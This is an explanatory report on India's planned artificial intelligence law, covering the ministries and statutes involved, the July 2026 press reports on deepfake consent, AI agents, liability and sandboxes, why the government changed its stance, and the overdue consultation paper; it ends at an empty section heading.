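# India's planned law on artificial intelligence, deepfakes and AI agents

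## Which laws and institutions does the plan build on?

India's national government is planning a separate law on artificial intelligence (AI). According to press reports in July 2026, it would mainly require consent for deepfakes, limit AI agents, set rules on liability for harm, and provide for supervised trials in finance and public services. The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY), which is responsible for national rules on the internet and AI, has not published a bill. Its minister promised a consultation paper for the autumn of 2026, but the paper was overdue by 6 December.

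India has no general AI statute. The government, the financial regulators and the courts govern AI through existing laws, mainly the Information Technology Act, 2000 (the IT Act), the Digital Personal Data Protection Act, 2023 (the DPDP Act) and the statutes that give the banking and securities regulators their powers.

A deepfake is synthetic media that shows a real person saying or doing something they did not say or do, such as a video in which a cricketer appears to recommend a betting app. An AI agent is an AI system that plans and carries out several steps towards a goal, using outside tools, with little human supervision. If a user asked for a train to Chennai under 2,000 rupees, an agent would search the timetable, compare fares, fill in the booking form and pay. A regulatory sandbox is a live trial of a new product under a regulator's supervision, with limits on who can use it, for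 how long and under what conditions. A start-up might offer payments by voice command to 5,000 customers for six months, with a cap on each payment.

### The ministry and the people who speak for it

The *India AI Regulatory Tracker* (2026), by the law firm AZB & Partners, calls MeitY the "nodal" ministry for information technology, meaning that it leads on the subject for the whole central government. MeitY makes policy and issues and enforces rules. India has no separate AI regulator. *AI laws and regulation in India*, an overview by the law firm CMS, describes MeitY as the main enforcer for AI-generated content, though only indirectly, through its authority over online platforms.

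Two people usually speak for the ministry. Ashwini Vaishnaw, the minister, answers for it in Parliament, and S. Krishnan, the secretary, is its most senior civil servant. On 8 October 2026, Vaishnaw said that a consultation paper on AI regulation would come within a month, with a focus on AI safety and deepfakes, as the news agency IANS reported in *Govt coming out with paper on AI regulations next month* (2026). Two months later the paper had not appeared, and the ministry cited developments in advanced AI models, according to Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026). The two men's statements to reporters are evidence of what the government intends, but they don't impose duties on anyone.

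### Acts, rules and advice

Much of the argument over the plan depends on the difference between an Act and rules. Parliament passes an Act to set the framework, and the Act may authorise a ministry or regulator to make rules that fill in the details. PRS Legislative Research, a non-profit group that follows Parliament's work, explains in *Regarding IT Rules* that leaving details to rules is practical because a ministry can change a rule quickly, whereas Parliament must pass an amendment to change an Act, which may take a long time.

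The IT Act shows how the delegation works. Section 79 requires online platforms to follow guidelines that the central government may "prescribe", which Section 2 defines as prescribing by rules under the Act. Section 87, in the copy kept by the legal database Indian Kanoon, lists those guidelines among the subjects on which the government may make rules. MeitY used this power to issue the IT Rules of 2021, which set platforms' duties, and used it again in February 2026 to extend them to AI-generated media. The deadline for removing unlawful content illustrates how much a ministry can change this way without a vote in Parliament. Under the 2011 version of the rules, platforms had 36 hours after learning of a violation. Since February 2026 they have had three hours after an order from a court or the government.

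A ministry still cannot use rules to go beyond what the parent Act allows, and it must lay each rule before both Houses of Parliament for thirty days of sitting time. Parliament can modify or annul a rule but seldom does. In 2012, PRS Legislative Research's *Parliament to examine rules notified by the government* described such actions as "quite rare" and said the committees that examine rules lack resources. A motion by P. Rajeeve, a member of Parliament, to annul the 2011 platform rules prompted the article. PRS thought those rules may have exceeded the power the Act gave, but they stayed in place until the ministry replaced them in 2021.

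MeitY can therefore add AI duties for platforms without a new Act of Parliament, as long as they fit within the IT Act. The government would need a new Act to create a new criminal offence or a new regulator with its own powers.

Guidelines and advisories, such as MeitY's AI Governance Guidelines of 5 November 2025, rank below rules and are not binding by themselves. Draft rules have no legal force either, although they can show what a ministry intends. One draft, which MeitY published in March 2026 and revised in April, would require platforms to comply with the ministry's written advisories to keep their legal protection, according to AZB & Partners. If MeitY adopted it, advisories would become much closer to binding law. It was still a draft as of 1 July 2026.

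### From consultation paper to law in force

A consultation paper usually sets out a problem and some options and invites comments. It has no legal status, and the government can drop the matter. The chapter *Legislation* (2025) in the government's manual of parliamentary procedure describes the formal process for making a statute, which begins later.

The responsible ministry consults the interests and authorities concerned and works out what the law should contain. It then asks the Ministry of Law and Justice whether the law is necessary, given existing laws, and whether it would be constitutional. If the answer to both is yes, the Law Ministry's drafters write the bill, ordinarily within thirty days. On paper, at least, MeitY "will not attempt a draft" itself, but supplies instructions and background material and checks the result.

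Ministries are supposed to publish proposed legislation for public comment during this stage under a 2014 policy, but the policy is weakly worded. In the copy held by the Department of Telecommunications, the relevant clause provides that the details "may be kept in the public domain" for at least thirty days. According to an older count in The Hindu, the government had introduced 227 of 301 bills since 2014 without any prior consultation, and at least 40 of the remaining 74 did not get the full thirty days. Such figures depend on counts by outsiders because the Law Ministry keeps no records of these consultations, according to *The need and means for Pre-Legislative Consultation in India*, a study of the years 2014 to 2023. MeitY has sometimes consulted widely. It held meetings in seven cities on its data protection rules and received 6,915 comments, but nobody could force it to do the same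 for an AI bill.

The draft next goes to the Cabinet with a note on the need for the law and its implications. Once the Cabinet approves, the minister gives one of the two Houses notice, normally seven days for the Lok Sabha (the lower house) or five for the Rajya Sabha (the upper house). According to the Parliament of India, each House takes a bill through three readings. The first is its introduction. At the second, members debate the principles and then the clauses, and they may send the bill to a committee, which can add months. The third is the final vote. If the Houses disagree, or if one of them holds the bill for more than six months without passing it, the President can call a joint sitting. Once the bill passes, the President assents, withholds assent or returns it for reconsideration.

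The government can legislate faster by asking the President to sign an ordinance between sessions of Parliament. An ordinance has the force of an Act for a limited time, and Parliament must pass an Act to replace it if the law is to last. Nothing on record suggests that the government plans an ordinance for AI.

An Act may not take effect immediately after assent. Parliament often lets the government choose when it starts and set different dates for different parts, as in the opening section of the IT Act reproduced in WIPO's *Information Technology Act, 2000* (2000). The DPDP Act became law in August 2023, but its main duties start in May 2027. If an AI Act followed the same timetable, a bill passed in 2027 would bind companies from about the end of 2030.

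### How safe harbour works

Most of what MeitY can do about AI content today rests on section 79 of the IT Act, the "safe harbour", which grew out of a 2004 case. That December, a user of the auction site Bazee.com listed a disc with an indecent video for sale. According to the Delhi research institute ICRIER, the authorities arrested both the seller and the site's chief executive, Avnish Bajaj, and charged them with the same offence, although Bajaj had neither made nor listed the video. In 2008 Parliament amended the Act to exempt intermediaries from liability for other people's content. PRS Legislative Research's *Rules and Regulations Review* treats this amendment as the start of the present system.

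An intermediary is anyone who receives, stores or transmits an electronic record on behalf of another person, or provides a service with respect to that record. The statutory definition, reprinted in the Income Tax Department's *Definitions*, includes telecom companies, search engines, online marketplaces, payment sites and cyber cafes. Social networks are not listed because they hardly existed when Parliament wrote the Act. They still qualify because they store and transmit what their users post, as Digital Planet explains in *Safe Harbour and Content Moderation Regulation in India* (2023). It is less clear whether a chatbot that composes its own answers could qualify.

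An intermediary must also play a passive part to qualify under section 79, whose text is in UNODC's *Base de données sur la législation*, a United Nations collection of national laws. It must either do no more than provide access to a system over which others send or store material, or avoid starting the transmission, choosing who receives it, or selecting or modifying what it contains. In both cases it must observe "due diligence" and follow the government's guidelines. The IT Rules set out these duties, which include terms of use, a channel for complaints and, since February 2026, labels on certain AI-made media.

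A service that meets all this still loses the protection if it conspired in the unlawful act, or helped or induced someone to commit it. It also loses the protection if it fails to remove unlawful material promptly after gaining "actual knowledge" of it or receiving a notice from the government. The Supreme Court narrowed this last condition in *Shreya Singhal v. Union of India* (2015). Actual knowledge now requires a court order, so a complaint from the person concerned does not by itself end the protection under this clause.

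Suppose a user of a social network falsely writes that Asha, who runs a restaurant in Pune, went to prison for fraud. The user is responsible for the post from the moment it appears, and safe harbour does not protect him. Asha cannot hold the network liable, because it stored the post on his behalf, did not write or edit it, and has followed the IT Rules. She then obtains a court order for the post's removal. If the network takes the post down in time, it keeps its protection. If it ignores the order, it loses the protection for that post, and Asha can sue the network as well as the user.

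If the network loses its exemption under section 79, Asha must still prove defamation and the network's part in it, and a court might find for the network. Section 79 removes liability that some other law would otherwise impose, so without it the network is in the position of an ordinary defendant. NeGD's *The Information Technology Act 2000*, an official digest of the statute, says the penalty for failing in due diligence is loss of the exemption, but it overstates the effect of that loss by adding "so the intermediary becomes liable" for the content.

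Even so, the threat works well enough, perhaps too well. A platform earns almost nothing from any single post, while a lawsuit can be expensive, so deleting is safer. PRS Legislative Research cited an experiment in which the Centre for Internet and Society, a research group in Bangalore, sent platforms fake notices and found that some platforms removed harmless content. That was under the 2011 rules, before the Supreme Court's decision, but the incentive to delete remains.

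Safe harbour also gives MeitY leverage only over intermediaries. Someone who makes a deepfake at home, or a bank that uses an AI agent to approve its own loans, has no such protection to lose. Other laws may apply to them, including the criminal code and the Consumer Protection Act, 2019, but the IT Rules on AI-made media do not.

### The data protection law

The DPDP Act covers personal data in digital form. It places duties on any organisation that decides why and how to process such data, called a "data fiduciary". The organisation must generally ask for consent in a clear notice, use the data only for the stated purpose, keep it secure and report breaches. Individuals can see, correct and in some cases erase their data, and can withdraw consent. Penalties for failing to keep reasonable safeguards run up to 250 crore (2.5 billion) rupees, according to the Press Information Bureau's *DPDP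 Rules, 2025 Notified* (2025). Only the institutional provisions started when the rules were published in November 2025, although the same document calls their publication the "full operationalisation" of the Act. Registration of consent managers, companies through which people can give and withdraw consent in one place, opened on 13 November 2026. The main duties and the penalties start on 13 May 2027, according to *India opens consent manager registration with a ₹2 crore net worth floor* (Rijo, 2026). Some official and legal summaries, including the Delhi government's *Phased Implementation under Rule 1(2) of the Digital Personal Data Protection Rules*, put each date one day later.

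The Act makes a Data Protection Board responsible for enforcement, but in mid-November 2026 the Board had no chairperson or members. MeitY had invited applications for a chairperson and four members on 6 May. The appointments were still not final on 14 November, according to an unnamed ministry official cited in Hindustan Times' *Six months on, Data Protection Board of India still without chairperson, members* (2026). On the same day, MeitY announced that companies could apply to the Board for registration.

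### The financial regulators

The Reserve Bank of India (RBI) is the central bank. It licenses and supervises banks, oversees other lenders and authorises payment systems, so a company that wants an AI agent to move customers' money will eventually have to deal with it. The Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI), a statutory body since 1992, protects investors and regulates the securities market, including stock exchanges, brokers and investment advisers. Both can set binding rules for the firms they supervise without waiting for MeitY, and SEBI has already done so on AI. According to AZB & Partners, regulations SEBI amended in February 2025 make the firms it supervises responsible for the AI tools they use, whether they built or bought them. The RBI's main document on AI, an August 2025 committee report with 26 recommendations, is only guidance.

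## What was reported in July 2026, and how firm is it?

Most of what the public knows about the planned law comes from a 22 July 2026 article in The Indian Express, a national daily. The ministry did not publish a bill or an outline alongside it.

The newspaper appears not to have named its sources. Ease My Prep's *AI law may cover agent autonomy, deepfakes* (2026) keeps the original wording, "The Indian Express has learnt", which newspapers use for information from people they don't identify. The article's contents are known mainly through summaries by Ease My Prep and other companies that coach candidates for India's civil service exam. These summaries agree on nearly all the main points, but since they all condense the same article, their agreement is good evidence of what the newspaper printed and no evidence that its sources were right.

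### What The Indian Express reported

The law was "likely to be separate" from the IT Act, according to Ease My Prep's *Centre weighs curbs on AI autonomy, consent rules for deepfakes* (2026), the fullest of the summaries. Either a separate Act or an amended IT Act could cover more than intermediaries, so the choice between them is partly one of form.

MeitY had asked its cyber laws division to look for gaps in the IT Act and its rules. This is an early stage. The analysis would help MeitY persuade the Law Ministry that a bill is necessary, but it could also lead to a few amendments, or to the conclusion that existing law is enough.

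For synthetic media, the ministry was considering a "consent-based framework", because most deepfakes use people's images or videos without their permission. Labels do not solve that problem, since a jeweller could correctly label an advertisement that used an AI-generated likeness of an actor without the actor's consent. The summaries do not specify who would have to obtain consent, or whether satire and news would be exempt. Anantam IAS's *India's Emerging AI Law* (2026), another coaching company's account, extends the idea to a person's voice. Including voice would be sensible, but the other summaries mention only images and videos, so the company may have added it itself.

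The newspaper also pointed out a gap in data protection. The DPDP Act does not apply to personal data that people have themselves made public. If Asha, the restaurant owner in Pune, posts a photograph of herself on an open profile, an AI company that copies it does not need her consent under that Act. According to Ease My Prep, questions of consent and data ownership "merit further examination", which is not a proposal.

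The government was weighing how much autonomy to allow AI agents and whether they may keep and reuse data. For the agent that books a train to Chennai, the first issue is whether it may pay without asking the user again. The second is whether it may store her card number and identity document and use them next month to book a hotel. The article's online headline referred to "curbs" on autonomy, but the summaries describe an open question. The government could ban some actions, require a person to approve them, or leave the matter to each sector's regulator.

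As of July, MeitY also planned to consult the RBI and SEBI about a regulatory sandbox for AI in "high-impact areas like finance and public services". None of the summaries reports that either regulator had agreed. Both regulate only finance, so another body would have to oversee a trial in a public service such as a state government's pension office.

Liability seems to have been the least settled subject. Safe harbour is hard to apply to an AI model because it generates its own answers, often without a traceable source. The government had therefore asked two private-sector legal experts, whom the summaries do not name, to each draft a liability framework. If the report is accurate, the ministry did not yet have a position, since it would have had little reason to commission competing drafts if it did.

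Vision IAS's *Centre weighs curbs on AI autonomy, consent rules for deepfakes* (2026) also reports that India was examining Singapore's governance framework for AI agents as a possible model. This is the least well supported of the reported items because it appears only in that summary, though the other coaching companies may have left it out to save space.

### A second newspaper on the same day

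Business Standard, a financial daily, published a report on 22 July. Outlook Business' *What is safe harbour and why is India rethinking it* compares it with The Indian Express's report. Both newspapers reported a search for gaps in the IT Act, a debate over the liability of AI companies, and plans to regulate synthetic media. Outlook Business credits the concern about AI agents to The Indian Express alone. The two lawyers and the consultation with the RBI and SEBI also seem to appear only in that newspaper's report.

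Business Standard's Hindi edition reported that the government "may" set a general risk framework for companies that want to launch new AI services in India (Ojha, 2026, *AI पर सख्त नियमों की तैयारी!*, "Preparing strict rules on AI!"). The Indian Express did not report this framework, which could affect more companies than anything in its article because it would apply to ordinary new products as well as to deepfakes and agents. AskFuzz's *India develops well calibrated AI law framework*, an automated news digest, adds that the framework would set out "dos and don'ts" for AI tools.

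The digest also quotes an unnamed official from the Business Standard report, who said that AI companies currently count as internet intermediaries and that it was "not a fair" argument for them to disclaim responsibility because they only provide a tool. The first claim is legally doubtful. About a week later, the government told Parliament that the status of a generative AI service depends on what it does, as Outlook India's *Generative AI safe harbour status dependent on function* reported. The official's remark shows one official's leaning on liability, but it does not establish the ministry's legal position.

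The second newspaper's report adds some support, although both papers may have spoken to the same people. Published documents are a more independent check, and they make parts of the story quite plausible. MeitY's AI Governance Guidelines of November 2025 had already recommended a systematic search for legal gaps. They also recommended changes to the IT Act on liability and safe harbour, according to Khaitan & Co's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025), a law firm's summary. Anantam IAS lists trials of regulatory sandboxes in high-risk fields among the Guidelines' planned actions. Khaitan & Co (2026) reported that in April 2026 the government set up the AI Governance and Economic Group, which Vaishnaw chairs and whose tasks include identifying regulatory gaps and assessing whether laws need to be amended.

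Someone at MeitY is therefore probably reviewing the IT Act. But the Guidelines called for "targeted amendments" and concluded that existing laws could deal with many of the risks, which supports the reported gap analysis much more than the reported separate statute.

### What named officials have confirmed

The evidence for a separate statute is better, and it predates the Indian Express article. On 3 July, Krishnan, the ministry's secretary, told reporters that "probably the time has come to look at a separate legislation", but he would not give a date, according to The Pioneer's *Time has come for separate AI law, says IT Secretary* (2026). *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region* (Nadkarni, 2026) reports that he said six days later that the ministry would consult interested groups and begin drafting. It was therefore already public that a law was under consideration, and the Indian Express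 added what the law might contain.

Officials have confirmed much less about that. On 19 July, Krishnan spoke in general terms of "safeguards and guardrails" for AI platforms and said that India was studying how other jurisdictions regulate AI, according to IANS's *India working on balanced AI regulatory framework with safeguards, innovation in focus* (2026). IANS mentions the approaches of the United States, the European Union and international forums, but not Singapore's.

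Rediff's *Government To Release AI Regulation Consultation Paper Within A Month* (2026) reports that the consultation paper Vaishnaw promised in October would cover AI safety, deepfakes, a "human-first approach" and training in AI skills. Deepfakes are thus the only specific item from the July article that the minister confirmed then, and he did not commit the government to a consent rule. He did not mention agents, liability or sandboxes, but this is weak evidence that the government had dropped them, because "AI safety" is broad enough to include all three and a few remarks to reporters may not have listed everything in the paper.

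An earlier report of a planned AI law also gives reason for caution. In November 2025, Financial Express' *New AI Law to Be Modelled on IT Act* reported that a full AI law "will follow" the labelling rules then in draft, and that the government would introduce a bill on deepfakes. A month later, according to Nadkarni, the government still said it preferred to rely on existing laws as far as possible. No bill had appeared a year after the newspaper's report. The report may have accurately described what some officials wanted at the time, but officials can want a law for years without persuading their colleagues to support it.

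The table below words each item about as strongly as the evidence allows.

| Item | Main source | Firmness |
|---|---|---|
| MeitY is considering a separate AI law | Krishnan, in The Pioneer | Confirmed by a named official |
| The government wants to address deepfakes | Vaishnaw, in Rediff | Confirmed by a named official |
| MeitY is reviewing the IT Act for gaps | Both newspapers, through Outlook Business | Unnamed sources, but the Guidelines recommended it |
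| MeitY is considering a consent rule for synthetic media | The Indian Express, through Ease My Prep | Unnamed sources |
| The government is weighing limits on agents' autonomy and use of data | The Indian Express, through Ease My Prep | Unnamed sources, one newspaper |
| MeitY plans to consult the RBI and SEBI on a sandbox | The Indian Express, through Ease My Prep | Unnamed sources, one newspaper |
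| Two private-sector legal experts are drafting liability frameworks | The Indian Express, through Ease My Prep | Unnamed sources, one newspaper |
| The government may set a risk framework for new AI services | Business Standard, in Ojha | Unnamed sources, one newspaper |
| India is examining Singapore's framework for agents | The Indian Express, through Vision IAS | Unnamed sources, in one summary only |
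| Consent would extend to a person's voice | Anantam IAS | Probably a commentator's inference |

### How possibilities turned into rules

Some accounts described the law as a possibility in one place and as a decision in another. SuperKalam's *AI law may cover agent autonomy, deepfakes* says in its opening line that MeitY is drafting a law, but in its main text that the ministry is "considering" one. Ease My Prep did the same on 22 July, using "exploring" in its summary and "drafting" in its list of facts for students to learn. Drafting may well have begun by then, since Krishnan had announced it on 9 July, but neither company offered evidence that it had. In mid-August Nadkarni wrote that the form and scope of the law "remain to be seen". The government's answer in Parliament was even more cautious, referring to the normal legislative process "if new laws become necessary".

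There is no text of the law, so it is fair to say that India "is examining" or "is considering" these measures, but not that the law "will ban autonomous agents" or "requires consent for deepfakes". Anantam IAS was more careful about this than its competitors. It told its students that no draft bill had come with the report and that they should read the items as proposals under examination.

Press coverage of labels shows the opposite mistake, presenting a law already in force as a plan. CMS calls the labelling duties in force since 20 February 2026 India's first binding obligations specific to AI. On 6 August Jitin Prasada, a junior minister at MeitY, described these duties to the Lok Sabha. IANS's *Govt strengthens framework to curb AI‑generated deepfakes; mandates faster takedown* (2026) correctly reported that platforms "are required" to provide clear labels and traceable metadata and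 to remove unlawful material within three hours. On the same day The New Indian Express' *Govt proposes three-hour deadline for takedown of unlawful AI content* (2026), apparently about the same statement, presented the deadline and the labels as proposed changes that "would require" platforms to act.

The summaries of the July article contain smaller errors of this kind. Vision IAS lists a duty to label AI-generated content "continuously" among past measures, but according to The Pioneer, the government had only proposed that labels stay visible throughout a video. Ease My Prep describes "April rules" for social media as already enacted, possibly confusing them with a draft that MeitY revised that month. An AI Act might extend the duty to label beyond platforms or make it harder for a later ministry to repeal, but platforms must already comply with the February rules.

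## Why did the government change its mind, and where does the law stand now?

In December 2025 the government told Parliament that India did not need a general AI law at that stage. By June 2026 the minister was talking about one. Officials have explained the change only in general terms, so most accounts of its cause are inferred from its timing. The change was also less abrupt than it appears, because the government had gone back and forth on the question since 2023.

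### The first attempts, in 2023 and 2024

In April 2023 the government told Parliament that it was "not considering bringing a law" on AI. But Carnegie India (2024), a think tank, points out that around the same time the government's IT ministry, MeitY, published a blueprint for a Digital India Act, a proposed successor to the IT Act. The blueprint included the "regulation of high-risk AI systems". Three years later MeitY still had not finished revising the IT Act, and Nadkarni suggested in July 2026 that the new AI law might become part of that revision.

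MeitY then took a much stricter approach. On 1 March 2024 it issued an advisory telling companies, with immediate effect, to get government permission before deploying certain AI models in India and to take steps against algorithmic discrimination and deepfakes. This was close to a licensing system, since a start-up might have had to wait for official approval before releasing a new chatbot to the public. After sharp criticism, MeitY replaced the advisory on 15 March with one that dropped the permission requirement.

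Critics doubted whether the advisories were legal and were unsure whom they covered, according to *India's foray into regulating AI*, an article from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. MeitY had tried to use letters to do what would normally require an Act, and the embarrassment may explain some of its caution over the next two years.

### The AI Governance Guidelines

MeitY took the opposite approach in the AI Governance Guidelines of 5 November 2025. The Guidelines set out seven principles, including "innovation over restraint" and "understandable by design". The other five call for AI that people can trust, that puts them first and treats them fairly, that is safe, resilient and sustainable, and for which someone is accountable. The recommendations fall into six areas, according to EconoTimes' *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks* (2026). A bank that followed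 "understandable by design" could tell a customer why its model refused her a loan, but the Guidelines give her no right to an explanation.

The argument for relying on existing law is that much of what people fear from AI is already illegal. Fraud is a crime whether the fraudster imitates a voice himself or uses software to do it. MeitY still recommended a wide search for legal gaps, which IANS reported would cover liability, data protection, copyright, content authentication and the misuse of generative AI.

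The Financial Express reported that same month that an AI law was coming, but the government contradicted the report in a statement to the Rajya Sabha on 19 December. It said it could rely on existing laws and the regulators of individual industries. The harms it named included bias, discrimination, exclusion and a lack of transparency, which mostly come from unfair decisions. According to EconoTimes, a single law for all sectors was not needed at that stage.

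The words "at that stage" left room for a change. Krishnan later said that he and Vaishnaw had both stated publicly that they would look at regulation "when the time is right". By that account, the government changed its view of the timing but not of the principle. This is only partly convincing, because "innovation over restraint" expresses more than a view about timing, and a government that expects to start drafting a law within seven months does not usually tell Parliament that existing laws are enough.

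The February 2026 amendment of the IT Rules was consistent with the December position, since it needed no new Act.

### From June to October 2026

The clearest early sign of a change came on 11 June 2026, when Vaishnaw gave an interview to the Press Trust of India, a news agency. He said that the world of AI was very different from the one in which Parliament passed the IT Act in 2000. Accounts differ on how firmly he called for a new law. Nadkarni reports him saying that the country needs a fresh AI-specific law, while The Pioneer reports him saying that a new legal framework "may be required". According to The Pioneer, he also said that the ministry was already talking to the industry and that the government would seek a balance between innovation and regulation.

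His reason is sound, but it doesn't explain why the government changed its mind, because the IT Act was just as out of date in December.

Krishnan was a little more specific on 3 July, when he spoke to reporters at a cybersecurity event held by the industry association CII. He said existing law had been adequate for the first concerns about AI, which the ministry had dealt with by making new rules under that law. But he added that "we may need to make a new law" (Kumar, 2026, *Govt weighs new AI law as evolving technology raises fresh concerns*), and called this "a conversation which has commenced". Six days later he announced consultations and the start of drafting, and on 22 July the press reported what the law might contain.

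On 8 October, at the Indian launch of the World Bank's annual development report, Vaishnaw said the time had come for an AI regulatory framework. He promised a consultation paper within a month, covering safety, deepfakes, skills, cybersecurity and "psychological disorders", according to The New Indian Express' *AI regulation framework in a month, safety and deepfakes key focus* (2026). The summaries of the July press report did not mention psychological disorders, by which he presumably meant harm to people who rely heavily on chatbots. The plan may have widened over the summer, or the minister may only have been listing his concerns.

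He also said that AI could not be regulated by law alone and that India needed a "techno-legal" solution, a phrase Indian officials use for a legal duty combined with a technical means of meeting it. The February rules on AI-made media, for example, require synthetic videos to carry traceable metadata. That requirement achieves little unless software can embed the metadata and other software can read it after someone has compressed and forwarded the video. The government is funding some of the technical work, including research on detecting deepfakes.

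Vaishnaw added that the industry "has to take the primary responsibility" for the risks. That could mean anything from a voluntary code to a statute that makes companies pay for every harm their products cause.

He did not clearly promise an Act that day. He said the paper would "form the basis for the regulations on AI" (Aryan, 2026, *India to release AI regulation consultation paper within 30 days, says Vaishnaw*), and a ministry can make some kinds of regulations under existing laws. He removed most of the doubt on 23 October, at a conference held by the broadcaster NDTV. According to *Govt to issue consultation paper on a new AI law* (Hindustan Times, 2026), he said that the risks of AI had crossed a "threshold" and that the time had come for a law.

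EconoTimes noted that Vaishnaw did not say why the government had changed its mind. He named banking, manufacturing, services, finance and insurance as sectors adopting AI quickly, but set out no duties for them. He said that human oversight should extend across AI systems and their uses, and urged the countries with the leading AI industries to agree on principles for evaluating the technology.

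A ministry would normally publish a consultation paper and read the replies before it started drafting, but Krishnan announced the drafting three months before Vaishnaw announced the paper. The drafting may not have got far by then. More worryingly, MeitY may have already chosen the law's main provisions and planned to consult only on the details.

### Deepfakes, agents or hacking?

Deepfakes are the risk that officials mention most often, and the courts were also dealing with them that summer. On 1 July the Delhi High Court ordered the removal of five posts after Raghav Chadha, a member of the Rajya Sabha, complained of deepfakes and altered images. On 5 August the Bombay High Court ordered platforms to remove AI-made material about Nitin Gadkari, a government minister, and his family. According to Nadkarni, the judges also asked why people had to go to court to have plainly abusive material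 removed. Their question is a reasonable argument for legislation.

It does not explain why the government moved in June, since both orders came after Vaishnaw's interview. MeitY was already worried enough about deepfakes in December 2023 to issue an advisory. Its new rules on them were less than four months old when Vaishnaw spoke, so it was early to conclude that they had failed. Krishnan said in July that existing law had so far been adequate for deepfakes. The law would probably deal in large part with deepfakes, but they probably had less to do with the government's decision to seek one.

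The evidence that AI agents changed the government's mind is even weaker. The July press report featured them prominently, but neither Vaishnaw nor Krishnan mentioned them in the remarks described above. The minister's call for human oversight comes closest, but it would apply to a model that only ranks job applicants as much as to an agent that books train tickets.

AI models with strong hacking ability fit the dates much better. In April 2026 the American company Anthropic limited access to its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to selected organisations because of a leap in its ability to attack software. In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit flaws, but the practical gain in finding them was unclear. A bank has reason to worry about the first finding alone, because many organisations run software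 with publicly known, unrepaired flaws, and their protection depends partly on how much skill and time an attacker needs to exploit them.

Indian authorities responded within weeks. SEBI issued an advisory on 5 May, and CERT-In, the national computer emergency response team, followed with a blueprint on 25 May. In early June the RBI gave banks and the other firms it regulates until 30 June to submit board-approved assessments of the gaps in their defences against advanced AI. Board approval makes the directors answerable for the assessment, as well as the technical staff. On 5 June the RBI's deputy governor, Swaminathan Janakiraman, confirmed that advisories had gone out and that Mythos-class models were under discussion at the RBI and in a forum of several regulators, according to Nadkarni.

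Vaishnaw's interview came six days later. In July, Krishnan spoke of "AI and cybersecurity" together when he explained why a new law might be needed, so an official has given cybersecurity as a reason on record. The link to Mythos in particular is an inference from the dates, and there are reasons to be cautious about it. Krishnan was speaking at a cybersecurity event, where the subject would naturally come up, and he had other threats in mind as well. The government had just asked Google and Apple to remove three Chinese apps from their stores after people used them to disable battery-powered vehicles remotely, and viral videos had shown electric rickshaws stopping. Kumar reports no role for AI in that case.

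An AI law would also only partly protect India against hacking. Parliament cannot stop a company in California from training a powerful model or a criminal abroad from using one. It could require developers to test their models before offering them in India. It could also make Indian companies strengthen their defences, but the RBI has shown that a regulator can already ask banks to do much of this. The new requirement would therefore matter mainly in sectors without a strong regulator.

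Another possible explanation, a more ordinary one, is the international AI summit that India hosted in February 2026. A government that wanted to attract AI companies and investors had an obvious reason not to announce a new law two months before it. This would account for both the December statement and the change by June, but it is a guess, and concern about cyberattacks may also have grown during the spring.

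### The bodies that coordinate AI policy

While planning the law, the government was also setting up the bodies MeitY had proposed in the Guidelines. The AI Governance and Economic Group coordinates policy between ministries, with support from a Technology and Policy Expert Committee. According to Nadkarni, the IndiaAI Safety Institute, part of the government's IndiaAI Mission, researches safety and develops tests, technical standards and risk assessment methods that suit Indian conditions. If a law required developers to show that a chatbot gave safe medical answers in Tamil as well as in English, the institute would be an obvious choice to design the test.

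These bodies exist to coordinate, advise and do research. Parliament has not given them the power to fine a company or order it to withdraw a product, so a law that relied on them for enforcement would have to grant those powers.

It isn't clear how involved the Governance and Economic Group is in the planned law, because the announcements have come from the minister and the secretary of MeitY. Vaishnaw chairs the group and heads the ministry, so the group is unlikely to be much of an independent check on the ministry's conclusions.

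The same people are also responsible for promoting AI. Krishnan said in July that ministries had submitted about 762 suggestions for where and how the government could use it. In his speech of 8 October, after discussing the dangers of deepfakes, Vaishnaw said the government estimated that it needed 10,000 graphics processors, the chips on which most AI runs, and was inviting bids for the first 5,000. He also described a list of approved companies that could bid for AI projects in government departments, as The New Indian Express reported. MeitY would thus be writing rules for products that it wants the rest of the government to buy. Promoting these products may teach it a good deal about them, but will also give it a reason to keep the rules light.

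### The overdue paper and Parliament's calendar

The consultation paper was due by about 8 November but was delayed. On 6 December, Hindustan Times reported that MeitY had cited developments in advanced AI models, and placed the delay in the context of "global concerns over AI and encryption".

Those concerns have some basis. In July 2026, Anthropic reported in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* that one of its models, working with a researcher, had found an attack that effectively halved the key strength of HAWK, a candidate American standard for digital signatures. Nobody had deployed HAWK, so no Indian bank was exposed. But computers use digital signatures to check that payment instructions and official documents are genuine, and a similar attack on a widely used method would be serious. It is uncertain whether MeitY had results of this kind in mind.

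If the ministry's explanation is complete, it strengthens the case that the most advanced models, and not just deepfakes, are now driving the plan. Rewriting a paper on AI safety would be reasonable if its section on cyberattacks had gone out of date. But the original deadline was ambitious. On 8 October Vaishnaw said "I will request the department to come out with" a paper, according to IANS, which suggests that he announced it before his officials had written much of it. By 23 October the deadline had changed from "within a month" to "in the coming weeks". If new models justify waiting in December, the same reason will probably still apply in March.

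There is no sign of urgency in Parliament's agenda either. In July The Week's *From FCRA to Vande Mataram* (2026) listed the main government bills for the monsoon session, on subjects from foreign donations to the number of Supreme Court judges, and none concerned AI. In *Crucial bills lined up for winter session in December first week*, published in mid-November, Nair (2026) expected the government to concentrate on enlarging the Lok Sabha and reserving a third of its seats for women, and perhaps on holding national and state elections together. The Lok Sabha passed the bills on seats on 1 December, before the winter session began.

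That session runs from 21 to 30 December, according to Prokerala's *Winter Session of Parliament to commence on Dec 21*, leaving seven weekdays excluding Christmas. A key priority is approving extra government spending, Nagaland Post's *Parl Winter Session from Dec 21-Dec 30* (2026) reports. No AI bill appears in these accounts.

To introduce a bill in December, the government would have to abandon the consultation that Vaishnaw has promised twice. If MeitY had published the paper on 7 December and allowed thirty days for comments, the period would have ended on 6 January, a week after the session closes. The bill would then still need drafting and Cabinet approval. Parliament's budget session usually runs from around the end of January into the spring, so a bill could be ready for its later weeks if everything went quickly. Given the record so far, the monsoon session of 2027 seems more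 realistic.

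## What must already be labelled or removed, and does it work?

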